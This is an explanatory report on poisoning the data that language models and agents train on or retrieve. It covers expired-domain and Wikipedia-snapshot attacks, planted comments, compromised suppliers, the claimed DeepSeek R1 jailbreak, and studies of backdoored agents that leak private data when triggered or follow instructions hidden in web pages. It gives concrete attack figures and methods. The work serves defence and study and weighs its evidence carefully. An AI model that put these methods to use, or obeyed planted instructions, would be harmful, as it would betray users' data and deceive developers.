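# Data poisoning of training and retrieval pipelines: five entry points, and backdoor and sabotage outcomes

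## How data reaches a model and what counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data that a machine-learning model learns from, or receives as context when it answers, to change the model's behaviour. Corrupting training data works because a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a large set of examples. Someone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the output without touching the program.

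Data poisoning predates chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2008, researchers poisoned a spam filter with training examples of spam that contained many words from ordinary emails, and the filter began to flag legitimate mail.

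Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn from more text than any staff could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens of training data for a model with 520 billion parameters. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers scrape much of this text from the public web.

### From a web page to an answer

A company, ACME, might publish a page announcing its quarterly results, and a user might later ask a chatbot what ACME earned. The page can reach the model by two routes.

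One way data reaches a model is through training. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the page as it stands at that moment. What it copies depends on the site's owner and on anyone else who can edit the page or has since bought the web address. The organisation that runs the crawler may be separate from the one that trains the model. The crawler's operator either passes on its copies as a dataset or publishes only a list of web addresses and leaves each user to download the contents (a distributed dataset). The developer receives the data over a network and stores it. Preprocessing programs then separate the text from the page's code, remove duplicates and discard whatever looks unsafe or badly written. When training starts, ACME's announcement, along with everything else in the dataset, shifts the parameters a little.

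Most poisoning studies assume that the attacker's text has already reached the training data, though filters could in principle remove it first. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces content from large-scale injection onto web pages, through the crawl and the filters, to the trained model's replies. Its measure, HALFLIFE, records whether injected content is still in the data after crawling, extraction and filtering. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue that the assumption that attackers have access to the data is often unjustified. They cite Meta's Llama models, for which much of the pretraining text came from the web but was filtered for safety and quality before use.

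An LLM goes through several rounds of training, each on different data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as instructions paired with good answers. A further round steers the model towards answers people favour, using preference data, in which people have compared answers and marked the better one.

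Opinions differ on how exposed the smaller fine-tuning datasets are. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, considers them easier to influence because they are narrower. By contrast, He and colleagues stress that developers supervise and clean this data closely, and that a later round of training can overwrite what the model learned in an earlier one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an attacker might infiltrate them, but acknowledge that how feasible this is in practice is less well studied. These arguments are based on how companies organise the work, not on counts of actual intrusions.

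The other route is through the prompt, the text that the model receives. Data supplied this way, called in-context data, affects the answer without changing the model's parameters. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an operator stores a collection of documents in an index that a program can search. When the question about ACME arrives, the program fetches the documents that rank as most relevant and places them in the prompt beside the question. The model uses both to compose its answer. In an example of RAG from Vassilev and colleagues, a financial assistant draws on ACME's announcement and gives a net income of $2.5 billion.

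This matters in practice when someone falsifies the announcement. An operator who finds the false copy can delete it from the collection, and the next answer will no longer draw on it. But if a model has already trained on the false copy, deleting it does not change the model.

The two routes can also connect. Hershkovitz points out that operators may later train a model on retrieved documents, which would encode in its parameters a falsehood that had previously appeared only in prompts.

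### What counts as poisoning

The definition has four parts, each of which excludes some cases: an attacker, an intention, a change to data, and the effect on behaviour that the attacker wants.

Poisoning requires an attacker, who can be an outsider or an employee. He et al. also use "poisoning" for constructive work, such as a developer planting a hidden trigger in training data to protect a proprietary model from theft. The technique is the same, but this case falls outside the definition because the person in charge of the data chose the result, so nobody corrupted anything.

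Poisoning differs from error in that it is deliberate. If an accountant mistypes the income on ACME's page, a model trained on the page may repeat the mistake just as it would repeat a planted lie. *Development-time threats*, a chapter of OWASP's open guide to AI security, calls accidental falsehood a real risk but places it outside the scope of security. Vassilev and colleagues also leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction between passive contamination and active poisoning.

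Intent matters for defence, even though a developer cannot tell from a false sentence alone whether someone planted it or made a mistake. An attacker, unlike someone who makes an accidental error, can shape the data to pass checks. OWASP therefore advises that ordinary data-quality checks help somewhat against poisoning but are not enough.

Machine-written text makes the line harder to apply. The *Lifecycle* survey notes that when a model's output re-enters training data without provenance (a record of where it came from and who changed it), both errors and the remains of attacks can reinforce themselves. An engineer who then passes on a planted falsehood means no harm, so it seems most sensible to judge by the intent of whoever first introduced the corruption, not of those who handled it later.

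An attacker may insert new items, alter existing ones, or alter only their labels. The attacker intends an effect, but it may never occur. If a filter removes the falsified announcement, the attacker has attempted poisoning and failed.

Tampering directly with a model is a different attack from data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call it model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters (weights), whereas a data poisoner controls some of the training examples. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also treats the supply of data and the supply of models separately, and warns that someone may alter a model's weights during transfer or storage. The two attacks can look identical from the outside because both produce a model that misbehaves, but they require different inspections. Verifying every file of the training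 data will not reveal changes made to the finished model.

The boundary between data poisoning and prompt injection is less settled. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies instructions that override those of the developer or the user. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because an LLM receives data and instructions through one channel, so the model can follow a sentence in a fetched document as if it were a command. They use the term "data poisoning" only for attacks on training, and treat an attacker's control over documents a model takes in at run time as the means of indirect prompt injection. OWASP, however, counts manipulating in-context data as data poisoning, because a RAG collection steers a model much as training data does.

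An attacker who changes the income figure on ACME's page gives the model a false fact but no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss the change. Adding a hidden line that tells the assistant to recommend ACME's shares does give the model an instruction. It therefore makes sense to follow OWASP on false content in retrieved documents and to reserve the term "prompt injection" for hidden instructions, though one document can contain both.

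### Where the poison enters, and what it produces

An entry point is the stage of the data's path at which someone corrupts it. OWASP lists several ways to poison data, and most of them correspond to a step in the path of ACME's page. This report groups them into five entry points.

| Way of poisoning listed by OWASP | Entry point |
|---|---|
| Entering false data into a system in operation, which later feeds training | At the source |
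| Changing data at the supplier, before delivery | At the supplier |
| Changing data at a supplier that trains a model on it and delivers the model | At the supplier, but the delivery is a model |
| Changing data on its way to storage | In transit |
| Changing data in storage during development | During storage and preprocessing |
| Manipulating in-context data | Through retrieved documents |

Some of these matches are loose. OWASP's example of data entered in operation is fake accounts that post glowing reviews so that a shop's recommendation system learns to promote the products. Text planted on the open web is not in the list itself but appears as a separate example. Fake reviews and planted text both belong at the source because the attacker acts before anyone has collected the data. Preprocessing is grouped with storage because both happen on the developer's side, and Hershkovitz describes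 attackers who compromise the preprocessing scripts and insert poisoned items at that stage. In-context data is somewhat broader than retrieved documents because it also includes worked examples that a user types into a prompt.

OWASP adds that insiders can carry out several of these attacks. For example, an employee might alter a stored file, or a contractor might mislabel items before delivery. Insiders are therefore a type of attacker rather than a separate entry point.

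A supplied model fits awkwardly among the entry points because it is not a dataset. A customer who downloads a finished model receives its parameters but may never see the text it was trained on, which leaves no data to inspect or clean. OWASP covers this case both in the list above and as a separate threat, supply-chain model poisoning, in which the supplier's model may carry the effects of bad data or of direct edits to its parameters. Only the use of bad data counts as data poisoning, and the customer often cannot tell which has occurred.

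Poisoning through any entry point can cause sabotage, where a model behaves badly on ordinary inputs, or a backdoor, where unwanted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. OWASP illustrates both with an attacker who breaks into the training database for an autonomous missile's camera system and adds pictures of houses labelled as fighter planes. The outcome is sabotage if the system then classifies ordinary houses as aircraft, and a backdoor if it does so only for houses with the trigger, a white cross on the door.

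A good set of test pictures may expose the sabotage, because it will include houses. It is unlikely to include houses with white crosses, which the attacker can paint when they want to trigger the backdoor. Taxonomies differ in how they classify attacks that target particular inputs without a planted mark.

### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the camera system is shown 200 houses with crosses and labels 180 of them as aircraft, the rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is how well the poisoned model performs on inputs without the trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants both figures high, because a model that fails everywhere is likely to be investigated. Hershkovitz reports that successful backdoors often have attack success rates above 90%, and that effective attacks keep clean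 accuracy within about one percentage point of the original model's. Sabotage has no trigger, so its success is measured by the fall in accuracy on ordinary inputs.

In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They measured attack success rate as the percentage of texts with the trigger in which the language switched, and clean accuracy as the percentage of texts without the trigger in which the language stayed the same. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, using prompts with a similar but different string. A backdoor that also activates on similar strings is imprecise, and ordinary users are more likely to trigger it by accident.

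An attack's success is not always a yes-or-no matter. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) generalises both measures, originally devised for classifiers, and notes that studies of text generation also use other metrics such as perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues wanted the trigger to produce gibberish, and they counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. That figure can't be compared directly with a 90% success rate from another study.

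The amount of poison can also be measured either as a poisoning rate, which is the share of the dataset that the attacker has corrupted, or as an absolute count of corrupted items. The two measures can give very different impressions. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of attacks on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, reports its results by rate. Attack success rose from zero with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned, while scores on standard benchmarks held steady. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 2% is 200 examples, which one contractor could write, but almost no one could poison 2% of a pretraining set.

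Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models were safer because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents constant. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the gibberish backdoor, but 100 were not. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier research, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens.

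The percentages fell by a factor of more than twenty while the attacker's workload stayed the same, so the count is the better guide to effort in this experiment. But a count from one training run may not carry over to a longer or shorter one. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured models at successive points in pretraining, using gibberish and language switching as the poison, and found that sensitivity depends on how far training has progressed and on model size.

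## Poisoning at the source

The source is wherever material exists before anyone collects it, such as a web page, an encyclopedia article, a code repository or a product review. An attacker at the source needs no access to the developer's computers or staff, only the ability to publish something or edit what others have published. Outsiders rarely know which pages will end up in a dataset, which makes these attacks harder. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that avoid this problem because the attacker knows in advance what people will collect.

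### Content that changes after the list is made

LAION-400M is a distributed dataset of about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. The list stays the same after its maintainers publish it, but the image at an address can change. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this, because the maintainer saw one image at the address and a later user downloads another.

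A simple way for an attacker to take control of a listed address is to buy its domain name. Domain holders pay a recurring fee, and once they stop paying, anyone else can register the name. The new holder can then return any picture for every listed address on that domain. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase receives the attacker's pictures.

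Carlini and colleagues measured the exposure by looking up every domain in ten datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar (a company that sells domain names) also listed it for sale. Five of the datasets show the range of exposure.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Observed downloads per month |
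|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 images. Older lists generally contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it. Its makers had taken nearly a year to build the list, and some of the domains they collected early on had expired before the release.

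An attacker can poison a dataset through an expired domain only if people still download the images rather than reuse an old copy. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for twelve months, answering each image request with a "not found" error. They received about 15 million requests per month, many from ordinary crawlers. They counted a dataset download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the listed images they controlled and at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed images. By this test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads over six months. The true number may be higher, because the test misses anyone who spreads a download over several IP addresses or fetches only a subset of a large dataset.

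The researchers also tested whether replacing images without changing their captions would affect a model. An attacker can work around the fixed captions by choosing web addresses whose captions already suit the purpose. In their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-and-text model on the result. The images all came from domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total. One version of the attack tried to make the model misclassify a particular image as an object of the attacker's choice, and it worked 60% of the time. Another tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as indecent, and it worked more than 90% of the time. The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions, but it tested only one model architecture from the early 2020s, so the percentages are weak evidence about current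 systems.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. It belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. By August 2022, about 183 million of the dataset's listed images had changed at least slightly, so an attacker's changes would not stand out, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the domains involved.

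Hershkovitz lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" among prominent real-world cases of poisoning, but the researchers poisoned no public dataset and made no edits to Wikipedia. Their work demonstrated that the attacks were feasible.

Carlini and colleagues report that six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, now publish cryptographic hashes of their images, which let a downloader discard any picture that has changed. Three large datasets that appeared after the researchers first released their paper did not provide hashes. LAION also replaced its largest collection with a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse material. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the clean-up removed 2,236 such links, but this does not address the problem of expired domains.

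Other maintainers have stopped relying on links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps its own archive of every image, partly because other people can change what an open-web link returns. Its images are in the public domain, which makes this possible. *MONET* (2026) also distributes the images themselves, about 71 million of which come from LAION, COYO and Conceptual 12M lists. Someone who buys a linked domain can no longer change what MONET's users download. But if someone had already replaced a picture when it was collected for MONET, the dataset would preserve the replacement.

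Nobody appears to have repeated the count of expired domains in 2025 or 2026. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) provides the nearest recent figure, a 76.1% download success rate for 371.8 million image links from DataComp, another distributed dataset. Some of the failed links may be on domains that haven't expired, since a site's owner can delete a picture and keep the site. The share of today's datasets that an attacker could buy, and the price, are therefore unknown.

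### Edits made just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia for free, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an attacker controls a page only briefly. Because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, dataset builders download a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia that its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, publishes on a regular schedule. A malicious edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

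The attacker has to predict when the program will copy a given article, which was fairly easy in 2022. Wikimedia made snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published the start time. Several programs then worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, taking nearly a day, so each article was copied at about the same interval after the start each time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could usually place an edit within an hour of the copying. From 18 months of edit records, they also estimated that about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit.

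The share of articles an attacker could poison is smaller than 32%, because an edit fails if the program has already copied the article or if a volunteer removes the edit before the program copies it. Carlini and colleagues knew each article's copying time only to within an interval, so they counted an edit as successful only if it came before the interval started and survived until it ended. With the best timing, edits to 6.5% of English articles met this condition. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median was 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the schedule more predictable.

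The 6.5% figure ignores bans and limits on how fast one account can edit, which Carlini and colleagues accept would probably keep an attacker well below it. They also chose the best timing after the fact, which raises the estimate. But the estimate is conservative in allowing only one attempt per article, since a real attacker could try again.

No newer estimate seems to exist. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reuses the 6.5% figure without measuring it again. Wikipedia's share of training data, however, has fallen. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset. Poisoning 6.5% of those would affect about 0.004% of the dataset's documents. But English Wikipedia has millions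 of articles, so the number of poisoned documents would still be far above the 250 that sufficed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

### Defences that rely on timing

Frontrunning works because the attacker needs control for only a few minutes. Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to lengthen that time.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then can't predict when during the snapshot an article will be copied, and has to keep the edit in place until it is. If reverting an edit takes an average time *Δ* and the snapshot takes a time *T*, the share of articles protected is about 1 − *Δ*/*T*. The researchers estimate *Δ* at 2.5 hours for English Wikipedia, so a randomly ordered snapshot lasting 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles. The calculation assumes that the attacker does not use a series of fake accounts to restore the edit each time someone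 removes it.

The other is to delay the snapshot's release. Wikimedia would copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in the meantime before releasing the copy. Only trusted moderators' corrections should be applied, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Based on the edit records, extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism reverted from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the snapshot. A day's delay matters little for a snapshot that people will train on for months.

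Both defences depend on someone noticing the edit. The 2.5 hours is an average, and obvious vandalism on popular pages pulls it down. An attacker can choose a neglected article, or a language with few moderators, where an edit may last for weeks and enter the snapshot despite both defences. A subtle change that looks correct to a human reader may last indefinitely. Timing doesn't help against split-view poisoning either, because an attacker who has bought a domain can wait as long as the defender does.

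Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem and suggested these defences. Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task in Wikimedia's public work tracker, Phabricator, records a January 2026 decision to publish a new export of page contents and stop the mid-month snapshot. In *SQL metadata files problem*, a respondent confirmed to The Anome, a bot operator, that the associated database files now come out only on the 1st of the month. An attacker therefore has half as many opportunities, but the date is still public.

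The new export reads from a separate database table rather than the older snapshot system, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists guaranteed service levels as the aim. An attacker would find frontrunning easier to time than in 2022 if the table takes every article as it stood at one announced moment, and harder if it leaves time for reverts to catch up. The file of current articles that many people download still comes from the older system. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, also offers a Wikipedia dataset prepared for machine learning, which it updated in May 2026, so not every developer starts from the same snapshot.

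### Comments on other people's pages

Most pretraining text comes from the wider web, where there is no published list to exploit and often no moderator. An attacker can still add text to many pages they don't own by posting comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimate how often such a comment would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in their own copies of these pages with planted text, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the training data.

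At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. This figure includes pages with no comment section, which a real attacker would skip. Among pages with comments, about 4% of planted texts survived, so roughly 6,300 attempts would be enough. Spam protection would raise that number, but Graf and colleagues could not measure its effect because they posted nothing on live sites.

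The target of 250 is also questionable because the planted comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used. It is an open question whether 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents.

Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. When trained on clean data, the largest model preferred the attacker's company 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% when it made up 0.1%. Instruction tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, leaving the largest model within three points of its clean counterpart. This supports He and colleagues' argument that later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, at least for mild preferences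 in small models.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. This check could flag a burst of planted comments, but it would also flag every lively discussion and miss any comment posted before the first crawl.

### Data that a running system collects

When a system learns from its users, an attacker doesn't have to guess what a crawler will pick up, because the operator collects whatever users type, click or rate.

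Fake reviews are one example of poisoning at the source. Suppose a shop trains its recommendation system on customer ratings, and a product has 40 genuine ratings that average three stars. Someone who adds 60 five-star ratings from fake accounts raises the average to 4.2. If those accounts also praise several popular products, the system may learn that people who like the popular products like this one too, and start recommending it to them. Real customers then click on it and buy it, and those clicks and purchases are used in the next round of training. Deleting the fake ratings at that point doesn't remove the genuine activity they led to, so the operator may have to retrain on data from before the attack.

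Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, is the usual example of users changing a system by talking to it. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 attributes Tay's racist and Holocaust-denying messages to users who poisoned its data, and Hershkovitz treats it as a case of users rapidly redirecting a model. Tay was a much simpler system than today's chatbots, but operators who train on conversations or on users' ratings of answers are still exposed to this kind of poisoning.

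Operators have an advantage over someone who scrapes the web because they control where the data comes in. A shop can accept ratings only from people who bought the product, limit how many one account can submit, and hold new ratings back for a while before training on them. Like the delayed snapshot, holding ratings back helps only if someone spots the fakes during the wait.

### Did planted text alter a DeepSeek model?

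The best-known claim of a successful attack at the source concerns R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, a post for the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) say that text in a public code repository became part of R1's training data and taught the model to ignore its safety rules. The repository belongs to Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, and held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden.

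Figueroa and Pliny observed only that R1 dropped its usual refusals when a short prompt mentioned Pliny by name and asked the model to behave like Pliny's jailbroken models. They say that this worked without a live internet connection, and conclude that R1 must have learned the behaviour in training. They describe no test of that conclusion. They do not show that the repository was in the training data, count how often the prompt succeeded, or compare it with a similar prompt that leaves out Pliny's name.

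A similar case involving Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max raises the question of live search. The Stack reports that Pliny got the model to produce obscene song lyrics, and by Pliny's own account its search tool fetched instructions he had planted online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks calls this indirect prompt injection, but says it would be data poisoning if a model had learned from the same repositories. Live search is therefore a better explanation for the Qwen case than poisoned training data.

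If search really was off for R1, training is the more likely of the two. But that could mean three things, and the evidence in the post fits all of them. R1 may have learned from the repository itself. It may have learned from the many public posts about Pliny, and so have known what kind of answer the prompt was meant to get. Or its safeguards may have been weak enough that a similar request without the name would also have worked, in which case the planted text made no difference.

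Intent is also uncertain. Figueroa and Pliny recount a July 2024 discussion about planting text for future models to learn from, but publishing a collection of jailbreaks is not in itself an attempt to corrupt anyone's training data. Pliny, who owns the repository and co-wrote the post, is also an interested party.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) later stated the claim more firmly in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors, writing that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", but they cite only the 0DIN post and so add no independent support. The claim could be tested properly, because DeepSeek has published R1's parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run the model without a search tool. The tester would repeat the prompt many times with Pliny's name, with an invented name and with no name. If only Pliny's name worked, that would suggest R1 had learned something about Pliny,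 but tracing this to the repository would require access to the training data.

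## Poisoning at the supplier

A supplier is any party that hands over data as a product or service. Dataset hosts such as Hugging Face and Kaggle publish collections that other people upload. Data brokers compile and sell collections. Labelling contractors attach labels to a customer's images or texts, write example answers for fine-tuning, or compare a model's answers to produce preference data. Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model generated, which makes that other model a supplier too.

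An attacker at a supplier poisons data that a customer already intends to train on, whereas poisoned web pages reach a training set only if a crawler collects them and the filters let them through.

Supply chains can be long. OWASP gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on data from source X. The base model came from vendor A, which claims to have trained it on sources Y and Z, and vendor B labelled the data from Z. The company may have a contract only with vendor A. Sherman (2025) points out in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief, that roles in the chain also overlap. Amazon, for instance, hosts other parties' datasets and uses training data to build its own products.

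### Malicious, compromised and honest suppliers

A malicious supplier deliberately poisons the data it delivers. A compromised supplier means no harm, but an intruder or a dishonest employee changes the data before delivery. An honest supplier can also pass on poison from its own sources. For example, a contractor writing questions and answers about company earnings might copy a figure from ACME's falsified page. Sherman describes a volunteer research group that unknowingly scrapes inaccurate websites to build a chatbot's training set, which counts as poisoning only if someone planted the inaccuracies.

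Poisoned data can look the same to the customer whether the supplier is malicious, was compromised, or unknowingly passed on data that was already poisoned, but asking the supplier gets different results in each case. A malicious supplier will lie. A compromised one can compare its files with older copies and may find the change. A supplier that received poisoned data can truthfully say that it altered nothing, which doesn't help the customer.

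Hugging Face, which hosts many of the datasets and models that developers download, suffered a break-in in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site), but it was still investigating, as Help Net Security noted in *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). It made a stronger claim about its own software, which it said it had "verified clean".

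By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the incident, according to Fortune (2026). Dubach's blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says the company found no unauthorised change that had shipped through its software supply chain and no database write from the machines it examined. Dubach cautions that these findings don't show that the intruders lacked write access. They are also weaker evidence than a comparison of every hosted dataset with a copy from before the break-in.

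### Why a few examples matter in a small dataset

One contributor can supply a noticeable share of a small fine-tuning set, but this only partly explains why poisoning the set works, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. A fine-tuning example also shows the model exactly how to respond to a particular request, whereas a web page containing a falsehood is one text among billions. And because fine-tuning comes late, less training follows that could overwrite what the model has learned.

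An attacker can also concentrate the poison on one subject. Suppose a preference dataset contains 10,000 comparisons, of which 200 concern a particular medicine. A labeller who reverses the choice in 150 of those changes only 1.5% of the dataset but 75% of the comparisons about the medicine. Developers often use such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. If the reward model learns to favour bad advice about the medicine, it will score that advice highly whenever the language model produces it. A filter that checks only the text of the answers can't detect the attack, because the labeller hasn't written or altered any text.

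Researchers first demonstrated attacks on fine-tuning data against models that only produced text. According to *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that poisoned instruction-tuning data can make a language model misclassify its input. Shu and colleagues showed the same year that poisoning can force a model to include particular terms in its answers. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues extended such attacks to preference data.

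### Poisoned traces for training agents

Boisvert and colleagues studied agents, which are language models that take actions such as clicking on web pages or calling software tools. Developers fine-tune agents on step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did, called traces. They can get traces from a vendor or a public repository, or they can have a powerful "teacher" model attempt tasks and train a smaller "student" model on its traces.

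The researchers tested poison at three points in this process: in traces from a data provider, in a base model that already contained a backdoor, and in the websites and tools that the teacher used while producing traces. In each case, the backdoor made the agent send private information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared, ideally while still completing the user's task. They used two standard sets of tasks, τ-Bench for customer service with software tools and WebArena for navigating websites.

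**Traces from a data provider.** The attacker poses as a vendor and supplies traces, some of which show the agent meeting the trigger and then leaking the data. Among about 4,000 customer-service traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 produced a rate of 97%. Among about 45,000 web examples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned ones that had any effect, and 454 produced a rate of 99%.

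The web dataset was about eleven times larger, but the number of poisoned examples needed for any effect was less than three times higher. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues, although the tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The sharp threshold could also help defenders. If a filter removed 60 of the 100 poisoned customer-service traces, the remaining 40 would probably be too few to have an effect, unless the attacker had expected this and supplied more.

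The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a customer who measured only performance would have no reason to suspect poisoning. Using a larger model didn't reduce the risk. When 5% of the customer-service traces were poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

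The attack's success depended on the trigger and the harmful action. At the same 5% rate on web tasks, a trigger that read like natural text worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a random-looking string of similar length. A backdoor that sent the agent to the attacker's website instead of leaking data worked 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks. A user would be likely to notice that, whereas an agent can leak data and still do its work.

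An attacker publishes a base model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. For customer service, the clean data was up to 5,000 examples, mostly of general tool use. For web tasks, it was the original dataset with every poisoned example removed. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was still above 90% in customer service and 100% on web tasks.

That seems to contradict He and colleagues' argument that later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. But the attackers had poisoned half of the customer-service examples and a quarter of the web examples, and a backdoor planted with a smaller share of poisoned examples might have faded.

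In a further test, the researchers took a model trained on only 5% poisoned traces and continued training it on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing them. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, while attack success remained at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the model was never penalised for leaking data. This may also explain why Graf and colleagues found that clean instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference for one company. That preference affected answers to ordinary questions, so ordinary training could correct it.

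**A tampered environment.** In the third attack, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output, without touching the dataset. The teacher follows the instruction while collecting traces, and the developer then trains the student on traces in which the teacher leaks data. In the web experiment, other models checked whether each trace made sense and discarded poor ones, but 1,242 poisoned examples still entered a dataset of about 54,000, and the attack succeeded 92% of the time. In the customer service experiment, 200 poisoned traces out of about 4,000 produced a success rate of 100%.

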